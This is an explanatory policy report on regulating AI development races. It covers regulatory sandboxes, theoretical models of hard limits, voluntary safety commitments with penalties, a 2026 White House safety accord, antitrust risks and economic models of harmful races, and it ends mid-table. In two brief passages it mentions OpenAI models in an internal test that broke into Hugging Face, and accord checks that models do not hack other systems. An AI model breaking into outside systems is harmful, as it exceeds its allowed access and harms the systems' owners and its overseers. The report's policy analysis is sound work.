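A sunset clause automatically puts a law back on the agenda, whereas lobbyists who oppose a permanent law must first get it there themselves. Lawmakers should therefore assume that a renewal may fail for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and choose what happens if it does with that in mind. Those who mainly fear an irreversible disaster should schedule a review of safety duties and put the expiry date on any ban on state rules. Those who think strict rules are the greater danger have reason to do the opposite.

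## Regulatory sandboxes: testing under a limit

Reviews and triggers help only if regulators have evidence to act on. A regulatory sandbox can provide some of it by letting a firm test a product under supervision and within limits, often with some rules relaxed, before most people can buy it.

The first sandbox was for finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed it in 2015 and opened it to applications in 2016. More than 50 countries have since set up their own, and governments now want to use the idea for AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology, including 31 national ones that focus on AI.

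### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has written a program that decides who can have a loan. Normally it would need full authorisation before it lent to anyone, which takes time and money. It applies to the sandbox instead, and if the FCA accepts it, the two agree on the terms of a test. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci, 2018) lists the FCA's default terms. A test lasts three to six months and includes enough customers to produce statistically useful data. The firm tells customers about the test and any compensation, and safeguards and milestones are in place before the test starts. The FCA can adjust all these terms to suit the firm.

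The start-up then lends to real people while the FCA watches the results. Afterwards, the start-up can drop the product or ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

A regulator could learn from such a test whether the program treats some borrowers unfairly. It could also learn whether its own rules make sense, such as whether a person needs to check every application. Lessons about rules are more valuable to lawmakers because they can improve the rules for every firm. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, recommends that regulators set the entry and exit criteria in advance and choose projects partly for what can be learned from them.

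### A developer who knows more than the regulator

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for testing under a limit. In its model, a technology is either safe or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. A developer decides how far to take it by choosing a level, *l*, which could stand for the computing power used to train an AI model or the number of people who use it. A higher level brings more benefit if the technology is safe and more damage if it is harmful. The developer can't lower the level later, just as people can't unlearn how to build a bomb.

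The developer learns about the danger over time but keeps what it learns to itself. It also accepts more risk than society would, for example because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or how fast, so Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by its worst case, the result if the developer learns in the way that makes that policy perform worst.

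The policy with the best worst case charges the developer a fixed fee to take part, imposes no tax that rises with the level, and sets a hard limit. The regulator moves the limit only when its own beliefs about the danger change.

The fee is the same however far the developer goes, so it does not affect when the developer stops. A tax on each further step might make the developer abandon a safe technology too early, and a subsidy might keep it going after bad news. With neither, a developer that sees enough danger to stop before the limit is doing what society would want, because society is more cautious than the developer. The limit is for cases where the developer wants to continue but society, knowing the same facts, would not.

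### How the limit is set

The paper gives its payoffs in general form, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that a safe technology at level *l* brings a benefit of *l* to the developer and to society. A harmful one costs the developer e^l and costs society twice as much. If *q* is the probability that the technology is safe, the expected payoffs are

Developer: q × l − (1 − q) × e^l

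Society: q × l − 2(1 − q) × e^l

Each payoff is highest where one more small step adds as much expected harm as expected benefit. This point is l = ln(q/(1 − q)) for the developer and l = ln(q/(2(1 − q))) for society.

| Confidence that the technology is safe | Developer stops at | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ln 9 = 2.20 | ln 4.5 = 1.50 |
| 95% | ln 19 = 2.94 | ln 9.5 = 2.25 |

The right limit depends on whether the regulator counts the fee as a gain. In the 2024 version of the paper, the regulator does, so it chooses the level that maximises the sum of the developer's and society's expected payoffs. At 90% confidence the sum is 1.8l − 0.3e^l, which is highest at ln 6, or 1.79. The fee equals the developer's whole expected gain, 1.11. In a revised version from November 2025, Koh and Sanguanmoo drop the fee unless the regulator wants revenue, and the limit is the level society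 prefers, 1.50. The rest of this example uses 1.50.

If the regulator's own research raised its confidence to 95%, and it expected to learn nothing more, it would move the limit to 2.25. The developer's assurance that it was 95% confident would not be enough, because a developer with excellent evidence of safety and one with barely enough to want to continue would both ask for a higher limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that asking developers to report their beliefs does not improve the worst case.

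### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Without a limit, a developer that is 90% confident the technology is harmless would go to 2.20. It would then run a test that exposes a harmful technology 53% of the time. If the test found harm, the developer would stop. Otherwise, its confidence would rise to 95% and it would go on to 2.94, although society at the same confidence would want to stop at 2.25.

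A clean test is weak evidence of safety, because a harmful technology would pass almost half the time. A developer that bears half of the harm can reasonably continue after a clean test, but the evidence is too weak to justify continuing from society's point of view. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism".

It can also happen repeatedly. After each clean test, the developer may be just confident enough to take another step and test again. The table compares society's expected results with what it would get if nobody developed the technology.

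| Situation | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Limit at 1.50 | At least 0.65 |
| No limit, and the developer learns nothing | 0.38 |
| No limit, and one test at 2.20 | 0.10 |
| No limit, and repeated slight reassurance up to level 10 | −6.6 |

Learning a little is worse here than learning nothing, because with repeated reassurance, each further unit of development adds 0.9 to the expected benefit and 1.8 to the expected harm. The losses can therefore grow without limit if the technology can keep advancing.

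Koh and Sanguanmoo think weak optimism is likely when harm is rare and extreme, as with pandemics, financial crashes or an AI catastrophe. Each year without a disaster makes everyone a little more confident. They contrast this with the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman that the way to make AI safe is by "iteratively and gradually releasing it". Developers probably learn a lot about common faults from gradual release, but they learn much less about failures that are very rare or that only more capable models could cause.

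### What the limit costs

A hard limit also holds back developers who are right to be confident. If the developer in the example privately became 99.9% sure that its technology was safe, society would want it to go to 6.21, but the limit would keep it at 1.50.

A tax could avoid this if the regulator knew the developer's payoffs. In the example, a tax of 0.5 on each unit of *l* would leave the developer with half of society's benefit if the technology was safe, and slightly more than half of society's loss if it was harmful. The developer would then choose almost exactly what society wants at any level of confidence, and could continue if it had excellent evidence of safety. Society's guaranteed gain would be somewhat lower than with the limit, but still at least 0.5.

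But suppose the regulator has misjudged the developer, which actually bears only a quarter of the harm. At 90% confidence, the same tax would let the developer go to 2.08 instead of 1.50, while a hard limit would work as well as before. The case for a limit is therefore strongest when regulators know little about both the developer's incentives and the danger, as seems to be true of frontier AI.

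Koh and Sanguanmoo defend choosing policies by their worst case for risky technologies, because the worst case is both plausible and very bad, but they do not think people should usually choose policies this way. They also note that the limit does little harm if the regulator learns quickly, because the regulator can then raise it soon after the evidence improves. Regulators learn quickly about drugs because trials produce clear results, but they may learn very little about AI unless they fund their own research.

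### Which real schemes have a hard limit?

Drug trials come closest to the policy in the model. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on a growing number of people in several phases. The company can stop at any time, and the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let it start the next phase. The company can't avoid the limit by skipping the trials and selling the drug. The FCA's sandbox is partly binding in the same way, because a firm whose product needs authorisation can't offer it to the public without permission.

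The EU's AI sandboxes are weaker in this respect. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) describe the stages a company goes through, from application and preparation to testing and an exit report. The exit report can serve as evidence in later audits, but it does not certify that the system complies with the law. Taking part is voluntary, and the core services are free for start-ups and small companies. If fundamental rights are not at risk, the authority may temporarily relax duties such as record-keeping, though the company stays liable for any harm. Some companies may join only for legal advice and run no new technical tests.

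Under Article 57, the authority can suspend a test if there is no way to reduce the risks enough. But a company can stay out of the sandbox and sell its system under the ordinary rules, which do not yet apply to high-risk systems.

Few of these sandboxes exist so far. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), only Spain had one running in August 2025. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. Five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. The European Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules for running sandboxes, so countries had to write their own.

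The Digital Omnibus, which postponed those rules, also moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. If a country opens its sandbox on that date, companies there will have four months to use it before the first of the postponed rules apply in December 2027. That is barely longer than the shortest FCA test. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus also included an EU-level sandbox run by its AI Office, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

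### The SANDBOX Act

US Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers test and sell products under modified or waived federal regulations. In *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*, Loesel (2025) supports the bill because developers currently have to follow rules designed for the "static software of decades past". For example, a rule that requires new approval after every change may suit a program that changes once a year but not one that changes every week.

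The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) objects that the bill would create "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Supporters of sandboxes have also criticized the bill. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), from the pro-market National Taxpayers Union Foundation, recommends separate sandboxes for different industries, open criteria for choosing firms, and narrower, shorter waivers, so that a waiver does not become a privilege. It also recommends that Congress use the results to reform the rules for everyone.

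Under the bill as introduced, a waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total. These terms limit how long a test runs but not its scale. A successful AI product can reach millions of people in much less than two years, so a regulator that wanted a hard limit on scale would have to write one into each waiver. The bill also would not restrain frontier developers who stayed outside the sandbox. Few federal rules restrict how companies train their models, so a waiver would exempt them from little.

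| Scheme | What it limits | Can a company go ahead without it? |
|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | The number of people who take the drug | No |
| FCA sandbox | The length of the test and the number of customers | Only with ordinary authorisation |
| Article 57 sandboxes | Whatever the authority and the company agree | Yes, under the ordinary rules |
| SANDBOX Act | The length of the waiver | Yes, under the ordinary rules |

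A cap on customer numbers does not limit the risks from models still in development. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were in an internal test and had no customers, so such a cap would have made no difference. A sandbox for frontier AI would need to limit what models can do and reach during development, as well as how many people use them.

### What a decade of financial sandboxes has shown

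Sandboxes seem to help firms raise money. In a study of the British scheme for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli and colleagues estimated that being in the sandbox led firms to raise 15% more capital. They also looked at survival and patents, and concluded that sandboxes help young financial technology firms raise capital and innovate.

Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of the first ten years, points out that this does not show why investors paid more. They may have learned something useful about the firms from the sandbox, or become less unsure about how the law would apply. But they may also have treated selection as a stamp of approval, in which case some of the money may have come at the expense of firms that were left out. Cornelli and colleagues say their results do not prove that sandboxes make society better off.

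There is much less evidence about safety. In its own 2017 assessment, the FCA said it had worked with firms to build suitable safeguards into their products, which shows that the safeguards existed but not that they protected anyone. A rise in funding doesn't show that the products are safe either, since investors may back a product that makes money by harming its customers.

The evidence on whether sandboxes improve rules is discouraging. Allen describes research by the legal scholar Douglas Sarro on Canadian regulators, who admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to a sandbox. The platforms were supposed to follow the normal rules when they left, but regulators kept supervising them with the sandbox's tools long afterwards. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance or had already hurt enough customers to attract public attention,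 so the sandbox gave them little early warning.

Sandboxes are also expensive. In a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report found that regulators didn't need a live test to settle most of the questions that came up, and could often settle them through an office that advises firms. A small country regulating AI might do better to start with such an office than with a full sandbox.

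Testing across borders has been even harder. In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to run tests in several countries at once. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

### Small tests and rare harms

A small test can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 10,000. A test with 1,000 users has a 90% chance of finding no injuries, yet the same product would injure about 1,000 people if ten million used it. A regulator that was 90% confident before the test that the product was safe should be only 91% confident after a test with no injuries. If it treated the result as proof and removed the limit, it would expose many more people to a product that might still be dangerous, which is what the limit exists to prevent.

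The firms in a sandbox are also unusual. Allen notes that a firm whose product already complies with the law has no need to join, and a firm that thinks the law doesn't apply to it won't bother. Regulators then choose among the applicants, often without clear criteria. Careless firms also have good reason to stay away from a regulator, so regulators may learn little about the companies that worry them most.

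A regulator that works closely with a few firms can lose its independence. Allen warns that officials may become "cheerleaders" for the firms they have picked and come to see the technology as those firms do, especially if they lack the expertise to question what they hear. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this support to a subsidy within the limit, which makes a firm less likely to stop after bad news. A regulator could reduce the problem by having officials who don't work with the firms decide whether a product may leave the sandbox, and by giving every firm the same relief once a test shows that a rule is unnecessary.

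None of these changes would remove the pressure from rivals. In a harmful race, a company that waits alone loses customers, so it will probably join a voluntary sandbox only if it expects to reach the market sooner, perhaps because of relaxed rules. Its faster route to market would then put more pressure on its rivals to hurry. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for an arms race in their model by treating the competitors as a single developer with a greater appetite for risk. Their limit restrains that developer because the developer cannot avoid it. To slow a real race, a limit would have to bind every company that could build a competing model, including companies abroad.

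## Voluntary safety commitments with penalties

A limit that binds every company can slow a dangerous race, but it also holds back development that would have been worth the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that a regulator could use without knowing whether a race is dangerous. Developers can choose whether to promise to act safely, and a regulator or a rival punishes only those who break the promise.

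### The trouble with punishing all unsafe development

The proposal grew out of the team's earlier work on punishment, which used the same model of a short race. In that work, a developer that skips precautions loses speed as a penalty. A strong penalty makes developers take precautions in the harmful-race zone, where this is better for society, but also in the innovation zone, where society would be better off if they took the risk.

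Suppose an unsafe developer would normally move at speed 1.5 and the penalty cuts this to 0.5. A safe rival moving at speed 1 now wins the race, so safe development spreads whatever the risk of a setback. If the probability of a setback is 0.2, developers who would each have earned 1.2 by being unsafe now earn 1 (the unit is still half the prize, spread over the rounds of the race). To avoid this loss, a regulator would have to estimate the risk and the speed in each race before deciding where to punish, with hardly any data.

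### A promise that needs two developers

In the new version, each developer says before the race whether it will commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If either refuses, both may do as they like without punishment. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Yes | Safe if the rival also promises, otherwise unsafe |
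| Punisher | Yes | The same, but also slows down a rival that breaks its promise |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Honest risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe without a promise | No | Always safe |

Committed developers and punishers are willing to race if their rival refuses to promise, and the scheme depends on this. If both developers promise and keep their word, each earns 1. If a committed developer meets an honest risk-taker, both are unsafe and each earns s(1 − p) on average, where s is the speed of unsafe development and p is the probability of a setback. Promising therefore pays when

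1 > s(1 − p),

which is exactly the condition for society to prefer safety. With s = 1.5, developers gain by promising if p is above 0.33 and by refusing if it is below. Without promises, competition selects safety only when p is above 0.78.

The table shows what each developer earns under three policies, assuming that penalties are strong enough to deter cheats.

| Setback probability | No punishment | Punish all unsafe development | Punish only broken promises |
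|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 (unsafe) | 1 (safe) | 1.2 (unsafe) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (unsafe) | 1 (safe) | 1 (safe) |
| 0.9 | 1 (safe) | 1 (safe) | 1 (safe) |

Han and colleagues found much the same pattern in simulations with the same prize and race length as in their original model. The most common type was honest risk-takers when the risk was low, punishers in the lower part of the harmful-race zone, and developers who were safe without a promise at higher risks. The results held when developers responded ten times more or ten times less strongly to each other's success.

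The regulator no longer needs to know p, but the developers still do. A company that believes p is 0.2 when it is 0.6 will refuse to commit to safety, and its rivals will then race too. The simulations cover only pairs of developers. Among five or six, it is more likely that at least one will make this mistake.

### Punishment by rivals or by a regulator

When rivals do the punishing, they slow themselves down too. In one of the paper's main examples, a punisher drops from speed 1 to 0.7 while the cheat drops from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins. In the other, the punisher gives up its entire speed to slow the cheat by the same amount, so the punisher stops and the cheat wins slowly. When punishing slows the punisher this much, some cheats remain in the population, but at a risk of 0.6, promises still reduced unsafe development for most penalty sizes.

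Punishment can also break down even when it takes few resources. A committed developer that never punishes anyone gets the same protection without using those resources. The population can therefore drift towards developers who keep their promises but do nothing about cheats, and cheats can then return.

An institution outside the race avoids both problems. Han and colleagues suggest that it would probably have to be international, and they find that its penalties have similar effects to punishment by rivals. When they cut the institution's penalty from 1 to 0.5, it prevented less unsafe development in the harmful-race zone.

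AI companies have some ways to punish each other. Nvidia sells chips to several other signatories of the White House Accord, and could refuse to supply any that broke its commitments. Nvidia would lose little while other customers were waiting for chips. But giving a supplier that much power is unattractive, and a joint refusal to deal with a competitor may be illegal.

### Catching cheats

The simulations assume that someone notices a broken promise after a single round. Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows how much detection the scheme needs. A cheat whose rival keeps its word earns 2s(1 − p) if nobody notices. If detection costs it the race and happens with probability d, cheating pays when

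2s(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1.

With s = 1.5 and a risk of p = 0.6, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At p = 0.4, a 44% chance is needed, because cheating is more profitable when the risk is lower. In a race between two developers, a 50% chance is enough throughout the harmful-race zone. With five developers, an 80% chance can be needed, because a successful cheat then gains the whole prize instead of a fifth of it.

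Those figures look achievable for something as easy to see as the release of an untested model, but much less so for careless work inside a company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who saw only what managers chose to show might not have found this out, so protecting whistleblowers probably matters as much to this scheme as the audits do.

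The penalty also has to be large. In the simulations, it cuts an unsafe developer's speed by at least a third. California's SB 53 is fairly close to the proposal, because it lets the state seek a civil penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it covers. Delaying the company's next release would be a much stronger penalty.

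### Developers who refuse

The scheme does not penalize developers for taking risks they never promised to avoid, on the assumption that those risks affect only the developers themselves. If the harm spreads to the public, the scheme can fail completely even when every developer keeps its commitments.

In the earlier race, where p is 0.2 and each setback harms outsiders nine times as much as it harms the developer, unsafe development is worse than no race at all. Developers still earn more by refusing to promise safety, so they refuse, and the regulator has nobody to punish. They start to make promises only when p reaches 0.33, however much outsiders stand to lose, whereas safety is better for society in this example from 0.03 upwards. Voluntary promises give developers no new reason to protect outsiders, although they can stop developers from harming each other.

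A government could pressure those who refuse to commit, for example by denying them public contracts. But strong enough pressure would make the commitment effectively compulsory, and over-regulation would return in the innovation zone.

A more promising approach is to use voluntary commitments only where a failure would mainly hurt the developer, and compulsory rules where it could hurt many other people. The regulator would then have to judge who a disaster would hurt rather than how likely it is, which is often easier. For example, nobody knows how likely an AI model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but most of the victims would clearly have no connection to the company.

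The European Union already combines voluntary commitments with compulsory rules. Companies can choose whether to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which offers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models still apply to it. This combination protects outsiders better than Han and colleagues' scheme, but it also regulates developers whose risks may be worth taking.

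### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

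The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. It also reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Trump's voluntary AI safety accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

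Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the commitment "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Adding fines would not resolve this objection, because it is hard to punish a company for breaking a promise whose content it decides. The January standards could resolve it if they are specific enough.

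In Han and colleagues' model, a promise without a penalty can be worse than no promise. At p = 0.6, a developer that openly refuses to promise and takes risks earns only 0.6, because committed rivals see its refusal and race too. A developer that promises and secretly cheats earns 1.2, because its rival holds back. So if the accord's signatories trust each other and cheating goes unpunished, the accord rewards those who cheat. Its audits reduce this danger if auditors report their findings outside the company, but the four layers require only that the board be told.

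Other laws may supply some of the missing penalties. Han and colleagues mention government action against deceptive business practices as one way to back up voluntary rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that advertised audits it had not carried out. Duball points out that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. Private lawsuits are another possibility, and OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach. But a lawsuit can take years, and a short race would end before it was resolved.

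### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than the accord in its 2023 safety policy, promising on its own to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, when Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that such commitments made little sense while competitors were speeding ahead. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

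The model supports this reasoning, since a developer that is safe alone loses a short race. By offering to pause only if others do, Anthropic moved from being "safe without a promise" to something like the committed strategy. But that strategy works in the model because developers can join an agreement that penalizes cheats, and no such agreement existed in February. Until one exists, Anthropic's conditional promise leaves it racing like the other developers.

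Chris Painter of METR told Time that he worried the danger might now rise gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Some signers want AI to develop faster, so the signers did not all object for the same reason.

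The critics have a good point about promises, even if Anthropic was right about pausing alone. Anthropic could rewrite its promise instead of breaking it, whereas a commitment in the simulations lasts for the whole race. Even California's law would not have prevented the change, since it lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Outsiders can rely on a promise only if it has a fixed term or if someone other than the company must agree to any change.

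### Antitrust law

Joint promises carry a legal risk that Anthropic's unilateral promise did not. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to produce less or release products later are among the most suspect. Good intentions alone are not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

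On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case looks difficult to win, because people can hold the same opinion without having made an agreement, and companies may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

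The scheme that Han and colleagues propose would be easier to attack than the accord because competitors explicitly agree to go more slowly, and in one version they punish whoever speeds up. Cartels work in much the same way. The accord is safer because it mostly concerns checks that each company makes on itself, but the signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they began discussing release dates at those meetings, the risk would rise sharply.

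Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is good reason to be wary of exemptions, because companies can use cooperation in the name of safety to avoid safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls.

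Guidance on what the government will not challenge would help with talks about testing methods or security flaws, but it would not stop customers, who brought the September suit, from suing for three times their losses. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can still be sued over it, but normally only for actual losses. Congress could offer similar terms for specific safety agreements. It could also set the penalties itself, as in the version of the scheme with an outside institution, so that rivals would not have to punish each other.

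## What makes a race harmful, according to recent economic models

Economic models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled developers who each choose once how much safety to give up for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains that each developer can rationally cut safety in order to win, even though this makes a disaster likely and no developer wins if one happens.

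In 2026 economists worked out more exactly when a race is harmful. The companies in their models look ahead and choose what is best for themselves, whereas the developers in Han and colleagues' model copy whoever has done well. In most of the 2026 models, a race is harmful if all the companies would do better by coordinating, and losses to the public add to that harm.

### When a company would stop

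*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing the same dangerous technology. Each company's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, and depends only on how advanced the leading company is. A company that stops developing can never restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has built.

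The hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A company whose rival has stopped should continue as long as the proportional gain in profit from advancing exceeds the hazard. Suppose another month of development would raise all its future profits by 2% and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average the company gains more than it loses, so it continues. If the chance of disaster were 3%, it would stop.

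Rivalry makes companies accept more danger. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if customers never switched suppliers, each company would gain 0.3 per unit of time from a better product and would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. If a better product also takes customers from an equally advanced rival, the gain is 0.8, and both companies may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. The extra 0.5 is only money that one company takes from the other, much like the prize in Han and colleagues' short race.

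Beyond that point, each company would stop if the other did, because the gain from advancing alone no longer justifies the danger. If they can observe each other immediately, one can stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. This limit isn't necessarily safe. In the example, the companies accept a hazard nearly three times as high as the one that would suit them both.

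### Slow news and distrust

If companies learn only later that a rival has stopped, the first company to stop keeps losing customers to its rival, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing AI.

Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has a hazard of 1, a gain of 0.5 from a company's own progress, a loss of 0.25 from its rival's progress and a discount rate of 0.1. If we read these as yearly rates, their formulas give the following values for a company, measured in years of its current profit:

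| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Both race until there is a disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops first and the rival never notices | 0.7 |
| It stops first and the rival notices after a year on average | 4.7 |
| The rival stops first and it notices after a year on average | 6.9 |
| Both stop now | 10 |

A company does better by stopping first than by racing forever if its rival would notice within 15 years on average. Waiting that long for a response is worthwhile only because racing is so dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. If the rival would take longer to notice, neither company would gain by stopping alone, and both could race until disaster struck. Both could also stop, but nothing in the model ensures that they would.

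The race does end when news is faster, though not always promptly. Each company would rather stop second (6.9) than first (4.7), so both may keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that if news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the time it takes to notice that a rival has stopped.

Distrust between companies is more dangerous than delayed news. Suppose, in the same example, that news takes two years on average and each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, they always race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may race forever or stop at once. Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50%, two companies that are willing to stop have at most a 4% chance of racing forever.

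These thresholds are low because a disaster is very likely. By the same formulas, if the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, companies would need to put the chance at about 38% to avoid a certain race to disaster. Companies can need more trust when the technology is less dangerous, because a company that stops alone gives up more.

Faster monitoring can also make it harder for companies to stop racing when trust is low. If each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, they can still stop together when news that one has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to reach the other. If the news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, a company does better by stopping first and letting its rival follow.

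### Pauses that companies can end

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that it ends the danger. Neither assumption fits AI well, because a company can resume training after a pause and an existing model can still do harm.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, companies can speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster can happen whenever the most advanced technology is ahead of safety knowledge, so if companies pause at that point, the risk continues until safety catches up. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

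The companies race if the hazard is low and pace themselves, even without a law, if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety improves at half that speed. Pacing then gives up 5% a year in profit growth, so the companies are better off pacing together if racing has an average hazard above 5% a year. But they may still race when the hazard is somewhat above that, because a company that expects its rival to race does not want to fall behind.

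Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less by waiting for it. But even if safety improved almost as fast as the technology could, companies might still race at some levels of hazard.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can secretly build a better model in-house can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. A monitor that checks only released models would therefore miss the models that matter most to the race.

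This version of the model still assumes that safety research moves at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. But AI companies do a good deal of safety research themselves and could cut it to save money, which would make pacing less attractive just when they needed it.

### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release a technology rather than when they stop developing it. Two companies can each release a product now or test it privately and decide later. A safe product earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for part of the damage. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the company can then withdraw it. Private tests may miss a danger but never flag a safe product as unsafe.

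In the model, a company that releases first has a first-mover advantage, meaning that it keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues suggest that this might happen with AI because early users provide data that improve the product, customers find it inconvenient to switch, and a company with a better model can use it to help build the next one.

Suppose that two companies are developing competing products and the first to release keeps 75% of the market. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and a catastrophe would cost a company as much as a safe product earns in one period. Suppose also that private tests show perfectly whether a product is safe. Releasing a product now would lose 0.10 of a period's profit on average (0.45 − 0.55) and reveal no more about its safety than testing would, so the companies would earn the most if both waited.

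A company that releases first gains an extra 25% of the market later if both products turn out to be safe. If the two products have exactly the same flaws, both are safe 45% of the time, so the expected gain from being first is 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11. This is more than the 0.10 a company loses by releasing first, so both companies release too early.

If the products' flaws are independent, both are safe only 20% of the time, and being first is worth only 0.05, so neither company would release alone. But if its rival releases now, a company that also releases has only half the market and so half the expected loss, also about 0.05. The gain is very slightly larger than this loss, so both companies may release out of fear of missing out, although both would earn more by waiting.

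Shared flaws therefore encourage premature release when private tests are good, but they can discourage release when private tests are poor, because a company can learn whether its own product is safe by letting its rival release first. If both companies reason this way, neither releases, even though they would earn more in total if both released and learned from the result.

Choi and colleagues find that the problem changes as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. For a first mover that keeps 75% of the market, and with the two periods counting equally, their formulas give these ranges:

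| Chance that a product is unsafe | Possible problem for the companies |
|---|---|
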